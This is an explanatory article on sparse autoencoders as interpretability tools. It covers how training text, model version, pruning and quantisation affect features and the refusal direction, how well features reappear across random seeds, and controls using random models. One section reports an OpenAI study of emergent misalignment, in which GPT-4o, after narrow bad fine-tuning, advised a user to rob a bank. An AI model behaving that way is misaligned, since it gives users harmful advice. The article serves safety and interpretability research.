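In 2024 a team of interpretability researchers ran this test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. One of them had noticed that a Gemma Scope SAE needed many features to represent the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, and the team suspected the training text was the cause. They trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of the Qwen model, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical. The team wrapped the Pile documents in the model's chat format, so the format alone can't explain the results.

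They first took the usual measurements, on 20 passages of 2,048 tokens from each source.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Chat text | 57 | 0.39 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat text | 75 | 0.50 | 75.4% |
| Chat text | Web text | 71 | 0.62 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 0.28 | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on. On chat text, the web SAE used more features and still explained about six percentage points less of the variance. A user would probably notice that gap but might accept it, especially since the web SAE recovered 95% of the loss, compared with 96% for the chat SAE.

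The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, which a single feature from the chat SAE matched better than 32 features from the web SAE combined. The features with the largest weights also fired on different text. In the chat SAE, the top two fired on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests. In the web SAE, the top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The team looked at these features only briefly and cautioned that its interpretations might be wrong.

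In the web SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction was related to harm and fired on words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred. A user looking for a refusal feature might well choose it, although it would probably also fire on a news report about a bombing.

The team thinks this is because harmful requests are much rarer in web text than other mentions of harm. An SAE with 32,768 features reduces its error more by using them on common patterns than on rare ones. Templeton and colleagues had found that a dictionary needs more features to represent rarer concepts. A much wider SAE might therefore have found refusal even when trained on web text, but the team didn't test this.

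The team also trained two SAEs on the base version of Qwen to test whether the model's version mattered as much as the text. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, so for this concept, using the right text mattered more than using the right version of the model. The team studied one small model and trained one SAE per combination, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. But chance alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between one feature and 32.

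### How an average can hide the loss

The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so its error is too. If e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, then:

r − r̂ = ē(harmful) − ē(harmless)

An error that is the same on both kinds of request cancels out, however large it is, so only errors that differ between them remain, even if they are small. FVU counts both kinds of error without distinguishing them.

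Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful, the activations at the last token have a total variance of 100, and r has a squared length of 4. Each group's average lies half of r away from the overall average, so the difference between the groups contributes a quarter of r's squared length, or 1, to the variance. A dictionary that lost this difference completely would have an FVU only 0.01 higher. If 5% of the requests were harmful, the increase would be about 0.002.

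Yeo and colleagues found a milder case in Gemma 2 2B. They further trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for five layers, which Google had trained on the base model, on LMSYS-Chat-1M. They report similar losses for the original and chat-trained SAEs, but the cosine between the refusal direction r and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the original SAEs and 0.98 for the chat-trained ones. Even with the best scaling, a reconstruction misses a share of r's squared length equal to one minus the squared cosine, which is 26% for the original SAEs and 4% for the chat-trained ones.

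The losses differed more than that summary suggests. The table shows how much each SAE changed the chat model's loss at layer 15, the layer from which Yeo and colleagues took the refusal direction.

| Text | Original SAE | Chat-trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| The model's own replies | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Harmful requests | −0.28 | −0.02 |

On the model's replies, the original SAE raised the loss more than six times as much as the further-trained SAE, although the loss recovered was 0.98 for the original and 1.00 for the other. On the harmful requests, the original SAE had the lower loss, so a user who chose by that figure would have picked the SAE that rebuilt refusal less well. As in Google's own tests, a lower loss on users' text did not indicate a better dictionary. A user could have detected the problem from the loss on replies. The further training probably changed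 both the text and the model version, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the difference.

### From the base model to the chat model

Most evidence suggests that SAEs transfer well between versions of a model, at least on average. The 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer* reports that an SAE trained on a base model gives nearly the same loss in the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. In Mistral 7B, the base model's SAE increased loss by 0.10 nats and the chat model's by 0.08. The gap in explained variance was wider, with 61% for the base model's SAE and 69% for the chat model's.

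The post also found two exceptions. SAEs failed on a few tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These tokens were under 1% of the total, but they also caused errors in later tokens. The second failure was in transfer between the two versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed more than usual. If both sets of weights are public, a user can measure that difference before running any text.

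In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of text and model separately. They trained TopK SAEs on web text, using three layers of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching the test text to chat raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added 2–3%. The Qwen models showed little change, perhaps because the training data for their base versions already included many conversations. Changing the text therefore raised FVU about twice as much as changing the model, which agrees with the refusal experiment.

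Many of the features that fired were different in the two models, even though reconstruction was similar. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on identical web text and picked out the 13–17% of tokens on which the two activations differed most. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per token in each model, about 18 to 67 were shared. They call this feature drift, and argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features fire and adds few new ones.

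The overlap would presumably be higher on the other tokens, where the two models' activations were more alike. Some of the turnover may also come from near-ties at the TopK cutoff.

Refusal gives partial support to the idea of drift. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that fired more on harmful requests in the chat model, and another 64 chosen in the same way from the base model. The sets had only five features in common. The chat model's set matched the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for the base model's set. Existing features had clearly taken on a new role. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the squared length missing, so those 64 features were far from a full account of refusal. (The 0.86 from Yeo and colleagues isn't comparable, because they used every active feature, and a different SAE.)

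How well a base model's SAE works in the instruction-tuned version can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. When tested in the instruction-tuned model at six layers, the two versions' SAEs gave nearly identical results from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned model's SAE did. Ordinary language models may not follow this pattern, but a good result at a middle layer doesn't show that reuse will work at the last one.

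Researchers often rely on transfer when they study fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks. It argues that because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its features must reflect a real change in the model. The model's activations must have changed, but if a feature has begun to fire in new contexts, its old description may be wrong, and the change doesn't show that the model uses the described concept more. The SAE could also miss a change that falls outside the directions it learned.

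Even a large change may involve few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning shifted only a small subset of SAE features by much. An average over the whole dictionary would mostly reflect the features that changed little.

### Pruned and quantised models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are, so it can keep small weights that have large inputs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's SAEs on pruned Gemma models.

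| Model | Weights removed | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 |

The pruning method mattered more than the amount. In Gemma 3 1B, removing half the weights with Wanda doubled a small error, while magnitude pruning multiplied it by seven and cut the average number of features active on a token (L0) by more than half. The drop in L0 is a useful warning, because a user who saw only that a feature had stopped firing might conclude that pruning had removed the concept.

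A new dictionary isn't always better for a pruned model. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half of Gemma 2 2B's weights, then compared Google's layer 12 SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. The new SAEs explained more variance at all three attachment points: 86% against 80% for the attention output, 75% against 63% for the MLP output, and 88% against 87% for the residual stream. But in the residual stream, the original SAE raised the loss by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.17 for the new one. The comparison may not isolate the effect of pruning, because Gupte and colleagues trained the new SAEs on the Pile, mistakenly believing that Google had done the same.

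Gupte and colleagues left quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, to future work. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that quantisation can damage features without any sign in perplexity, which is calculated from the model's loss. It also notes that audits typically use features from full-precision models. Their results may therefore not hold for the quantised copies that people run.

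### A feature chosen on one dataset

A mismatch can also arise after download, when a user picks a feature using one set of examples and applies it to another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. They used Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma 2, so the dictionary and the model matched.

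They searched for features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which a passage may or may not contain the answer to a question. The best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a simple classifier trained on the full activations. They then tried the same features on four other datasets. Several did well on equations with missing variables, and a few did well on a similar set of reading questions and on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions.

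When Heindrich and colleagues searched the SAEs separately for each dataset, they always found features with over 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, but the features differed between datasets. Combining up to five of the SQuAD features didn't solve the transfer problem. The features did work on five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt, so passing a rewording test doesn't show that a feature will work on a different kind of question. The simple classifiers also transferred unevenly, so part of the difficulty may be that the model represents "answerability" differently for equations and for celebrities.

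### OpenAI's persona features

A dictionary trained on a base model and its pretraining documents can still reveal something important about a chat model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used their GPT-4o dictionary this way to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

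They had trained the dictionary on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents because they expected the representations behind such behaviour to form during pretraining. They then ran the chat model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. One feature, which they call "toxic persona", rose in every misaligned model they examined in this part of the study and separated those models perfectly from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers in the standard test. Changing the feature's strength confirmed that it affected the behaviour.

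Wang and colleagues examined the feature in both web documents and chats. In web documents, it fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fired on offensive passages and on prompts asking the model to play a character without ethical limits. These results are consistent, which is good evidence that the feature kept its meaning across the two kinds of text.

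The concept probably transferred because villains, unlike a chatbot's refusals, are common in web text. The dictionary also had 2.1 million features, 64 times as many as the Qwen SAEs, so it had more room for rare concepts. Wang and colleagues add that their fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was already known and easy to detect. They think longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on several sets of activations. The feature was also not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data. Some of these models gave a few misaligned answers, though many of those answers were close to incoherent.

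### A check on a few thousand examples

Users can test for all these problems with a few thousand of their own examples. No study here provides a passing threshold, so the results are most useful as comparisons.

1. Collect about 2,000 examples that contain the concept and 2,000 that don't, matched for length, format and topic. If all the harmful requests are long and all the harmless ones short, r will partly measure length. Set half the examples aside for the last step.
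2. Measure L0 and FVU at the tokens where the concept should matter, leaving out special tokens that the supplier excluded. Do this for the supplier's model on text like the supplier's, for the supplier's model on the new examples, and for the user's model on the new examples. An error that appears at the second measurement comes from the text, and one that appears only at the third comes from the model's version or compression.
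3. Calculate r and r̂ and their cosine, then repeat with only the top 1, 8 and 64 features. It also helps to calculate r separately on two halves of the examples. If those two directions have a cosine of only 0.9 with each other, the examples are too few or too varied to fault a dictionary that scores 0.9.
4. Check the descriptions of the features with the largest weights. For each one, draw 50 passages at random from those on which it fires, including weak activations, and mix them with passages on which it doesn't. Someone who can't see the activations then marks which passages fit the published description. If 45 of the 50 fit, the true share is probably between 78% and 97%. If only 20 fit, the feature needs a new description before anyone uses it as evidence.
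5. Test the chosen features on the examples set aside, and on at least one dataset from a different source. Count the passages that contain the concept but leave the feature silent, since the fourth step looks mainly for false alarms.

If the training text is at fault, the user can look for a dictionary trained on similar text or train the existing one further, as Yeo and colleagues did. This may not take much data. In the Qwen experiment, an SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the replies, rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on 400 million tokens of web text.

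## Same data, different seed: which features come back

Retraining a dictionary on better text changes its features, but some of that change would occur even on the original data if the run used a different seed, the number that determines the random weights training starts from. A feature that appears under only one seed may reflect that training run as much as it reflects the model.

### Matching features between two runs

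In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. The two runs differed only in their seed. Each SAE had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features are numbered arbitrarily in each run, so feature 500 in one need not match feature 500 in the other, and Paulo and Belrose first paired the features up. They calculated the cosine similarity between every direction in the first SAE and every direction in the second, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

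By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features, the figure was only 30%. Wider dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, since two directions that meet it can be about 46 degrees apart, with each capturing only 49% of the other's squared length. But it is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated.

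Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸). So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to come back, and the average for the whole dictionary is a poor predictor of whether any one feature will.

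### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Good reconstruction doesn't show that features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and generally very close to it at 50 million.

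Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found an even longer delay in a small model trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at an average best-match cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

The comparison with random dictionaries is useful because the chance level depends on the number of dimensions. Liu's figures imply a chance level of about 0.30 for this 128-dimensional model. An average of 0.30 would therefore be no evidence of agreement in that model, but it would be well above chance in Pythia 160M. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also illustrates the need for this baseline, with runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was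 still within 1.5% of the random level.

### Good descriptions without a match

Paulo and Belrose found good written descriptions for many of the features they could not match. They used a language model to describe each feature from examples, then asked it to predict from the description which new passages would activate the feature. Half the passages activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

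One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest partner the algorithm could give it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its large contrast. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

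A good description doesn't show that a feature would reappear if the dictionary were retrained with a different seed. Any single dictionary also lacks some easily interpretable features that another run would have found, so a user who searches one dictionary for a concept and finds nothing might find it in a dictionary trained with another seed.

### Gemma Scope's single seed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs can therefore be misleading, because two dictionaries of the same size that start with the same weights may end up with features pointing in similar directions partly for that reason. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed affected work by Balagansky and colleagues, who successfully matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers.

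Someone who finds a similar feature in two Gemma Scope SAEs can't count that as two independent discoveries. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained with extra seeds for one setting, so its users can make a fairer comparison, but only in that setting.

### Reappearance probability over 96 runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, k = 64 and the same billion tokens. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. Their estimate of a feature's reappearance probability is:

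p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ ÷ N

N is the number of other runs, here 95. Xᵢ is the number of those runs that contain at least one feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with that of feature i. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 runs would score 0.80.

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. (Another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for what seems to be the same setting, perhaps from a different number of runs.) Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

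They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared, but automatic feature descriptions could still score well. On this test, stability distinguished a trained model from a random one more reliably than the descriptions did.

### Why 75% doesn't contradict 42%

The average probability that a feature reappears is also the expected share of a dictionary's features found in one other run. Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30% are the same kind of figure, so the gap must come from what they trained and how they matched features.

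| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Activations | MLP output | MLP | Residual stream |
| Features | 32,768 | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Cosine of 0.7 needed for | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Found in another run | 42% | 30% | About 75% |

Paulo and Belrose used the stricter rule, since a pair of features had to pass on both encoder and decoder. They also allowed each feature only one partner, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same one. Each team also tried the other's way of pairing features and got nearly the same result.

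The share of unstable features can depend heavily on the model and the dictionary width. On layer 7 of Pythia 160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 6% of features were unstable in a dictionary of 16,384, 10% in one of 32,768 and 47% in one of 65,536. On GPT-2, the unstable share fell slightly as the dictionary grew. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap between their results and Paulo and Belrose's, because Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised the overlap. Neither study varied the differences between the two set-ups one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

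A stability figure is therefore hard to use without its matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores for the same pair of runs: the average best cosine, the share of features with a best cosine above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

All the figures in the table may also be higher than a user would get in practice, because each team fed the data to all its runs in the same order. This probably makes features easier to match, and another group repeating the training would be unlikely to use that order.

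### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by setting groups of features to zero. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. At those frequencies, the unstable groups accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings as the stable groups. Removing the unstable groups still barely changed the explained variance and only modestly raised the model's loss. Removing the stable groups did much more damage, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

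This is good evidence that unstable features matter little on average, but weaker evidence about any particular feature, because a rare effect may barely change the average loss.

Unstable features often fire on words that contain a particular string of letters, such as "cran", while stable features more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. In a test on 100 features, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

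### Different features, similar subspace

An unstable feature can disappear from the next run even if the information it carried is still there. Suppose part of the activation space has four dimensions, and one run learns these four directions:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

Another run learns four different ones:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

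Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every direction in the second set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the first, so no feature passes the 0.7 rule.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run occupied fewer dimensions than the same number of stable features, and the main directions of that smaller space also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. They then built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

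The artificial data show that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues accept that it may not be the only cause in real models. GPT-2 also matches the artificial data only loosely. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, which is a much less specific finding than a plane. The finding still suggests that a result based on many features, such as the reconstruction of the refusal direction, should depend less on the seed than a claim about one feature.

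### How many extra runs are enough

Few users can train 95 more dictionaries. Suppose someone trains three and finds a match for their feature in all of them. If the feature's true reappearance probability is p, the chance of three matches in three independent runs is p³. To find the lowest value of p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

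A feature that comes back in only 37% of runs would still pass this test once in twenty tries. The same calculation works for other numbers of runs.

| Extra runs, all with a match | Lowest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

The uncertainty is just as large for a feature with no match in three runs, which could still have a true match rate of up to 63%.

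Three matches are more reassuring if most features either nearly always return or nearly never do, as in GPT-2. For example, if half the features always come back, 10% never do, and the other 40% come back 60% of the time, the average is 74%, close to the GPT-2 figure. All of the first group, none of the second, and 22% of the third would match in all three runs, so about 85% of the features that match three times would be ones that always come back. But a user with only three extra runs can't know whether their own dictionary has this pattern.

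Korznikov and colleagues needed about twelve hours to train each SAE. At that rate, three more would take about 36 hours and 59 more would take about a month. The user would also need the supplier's settings and training text, which are not always public.

### Predicting stability from one run

Someone who can't retrain a dictionary may still be able to estimate which features are stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, published such a method in November 2026. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then tried to predict the label from six statistics that need only one run:

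- how often the feature fires
- how strongly it fires when it does
- how much the error grows on those tokens without it
- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder bias
- the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest ones in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding

With k = 64 and a billion training tokens, the six statistics together gave an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature scored higher than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On their own, firing frequency gave 0.610 and neighbour crowding gave 0.816.

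Features in crowded regions came back more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Crowded features have more neighbours, so they could simply be more likely to match by accident. To test this, Lim and colleagues rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched features also fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

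The method still needs several runs at first, because someone has to fit the predictor on features whose stability they know. Most users need to know whether a predictor fitted on one model works on another. The predictor fitted on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, almost as high as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.772 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's range. Rescaling requires no retraining, so a user could do it on a downloaded dictionary.

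The 0.869 figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. A feature that matched in both runs could also have a true match rate of only 22%, although a check with five seeds gave similar results. They haven't tested the method on other types of SAE, so its accuracy on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries is unknown. For now, users could reasonably rely on it to choose between candidate features, but not to certify one.

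A supplier can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in similar directions but fire on different inputs or at different strengths. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing paired features in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with its partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

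Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs whose directions stayed random. The pass rates cover all pairs, including those with low cosine similarity, so a low rate doesn't mean that most good matches fail.

Li's rule for predicting a pass from the directions is more informative. It required a cosine of at least 0.71 for the encoder and 0.96 for the decoder, and was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each setting. If language models are similar, a decoder cosine of 0.7 suggests that two features are related, but not that a user could swap one for the other in an experiment. All these studies used SAEs, so the figures may not apply to transcoders either.

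### Should consistency be a priority?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want suppliers to report agreement between runs along with reconstruction and sparsity, especially for dictionaries that others will reuse. They argue that steering a model with a feature, or removing that feature, assumes the feature is more than an accident of one run. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, they called consistency "an essential evaluation criterion". In the published version, they ask for it as a standard measure but accept that the computing budget of a one-off study may be better used for other things.

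Their own measure is the average cosine between decoder directions after the best one-to-one pairing. The best TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, which they take as proof that high consistency is achievable. But with an average of 0.80, far fewer than 80% of features may match. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80 and only half would pass the 0.7 rule. The features that fired least often had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent, so a good overall score gives little assurance that a rare feature will come back.

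The studies also disagree about which dictionaries are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK the best and ordinary ReLU SAEs the worst. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who classed 81% of ReLU features as stable at a similar sparsity, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance. Dead or rarely active features may explain some of the disagreement, since Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many of them, which lowered their average consistency. Until this is resolved, supposed stability isn't a good reason to choose one type of dictionary over another.

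Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from the same instability that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) supports this view with evidence from dictionaries of different sizes. It finds that larger dictionaries are unlikely to arrive at a single correct set of features, and that the choice of size is subjective.

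Features can be correct even when their consistency between runs is low, as an experiment by Song and colleagues shows. They trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each had spare features and used them differently. Song and colleagues also accept that consistent features can misrepresent the model.

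How much consistency across seeds matters depends on what the user wants to claim. Someone who uses a feature to detect French text can test it directly on French and other text, so it matters little whether another run would produce the same feature. But claims about how many features a model has for a concept, or that it has none, can depend on the seed. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of model sizes, for instance, would be stronger with a second set of transcoders trained from another seed.

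## Random dictionaries and simple probes as controls

A feature can appear in every training run and have an accurate description without showing anything the model has learned. It may track a pattern in the text that any network would pass on, or it may have scored best by chance among tens of thousands of candidates. Biologists rule out comparable errors in antibodies with a knockout control. The closest equivalent for a dictionary is to randomise the model, or part of the dictionary, and repeat the test. It also helps to check whether a simple method can do the same job on the same activations.

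### Dictionaries trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another was the model before training. As a noise control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of the same token had unrelated inputs.

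A language model described 100 sampled features from each SAE, based on example passages. It was then given new passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to classify whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the feature fired. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models.

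Some of the features show how this can happen. One from an untrained model fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Random weights still give a token a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn to detect it, and a short description will predict it well. Heap and colleagues also point out that random weights can preserve superposition. If an input is a sparse sum x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives:

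Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of different directions, but z is unchanged and just as sparse.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, its token entropy is:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. Only trained models had features that both fired on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average description score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a random GPT-2 supports the same conclusion.

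The forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from other researchers, who accepted the results but thought they were partly due to how the descriptions were produced. That is a reason to distrust the description score, and users see the same kind of score when they browse a public dictionary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating the comparison as a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to many randomised models and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The usual p-value is:

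p = (1 + number of random models that do as well) ÷ (1 + number of random models)

If the real model beats all 19 random models, p is 0.05. With one random model, p can't be lower than 0.5, so the comparison is only an informal check. The researcher can also randomise less than the whole model, for example by shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

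### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data exactly. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so that its first features have to give a usable reconstruction without the rest.)

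In the simpler setting, where every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

In the more realistic long-tailed setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all the features those three recovered were common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can remove much of its error while missing most of the true features.

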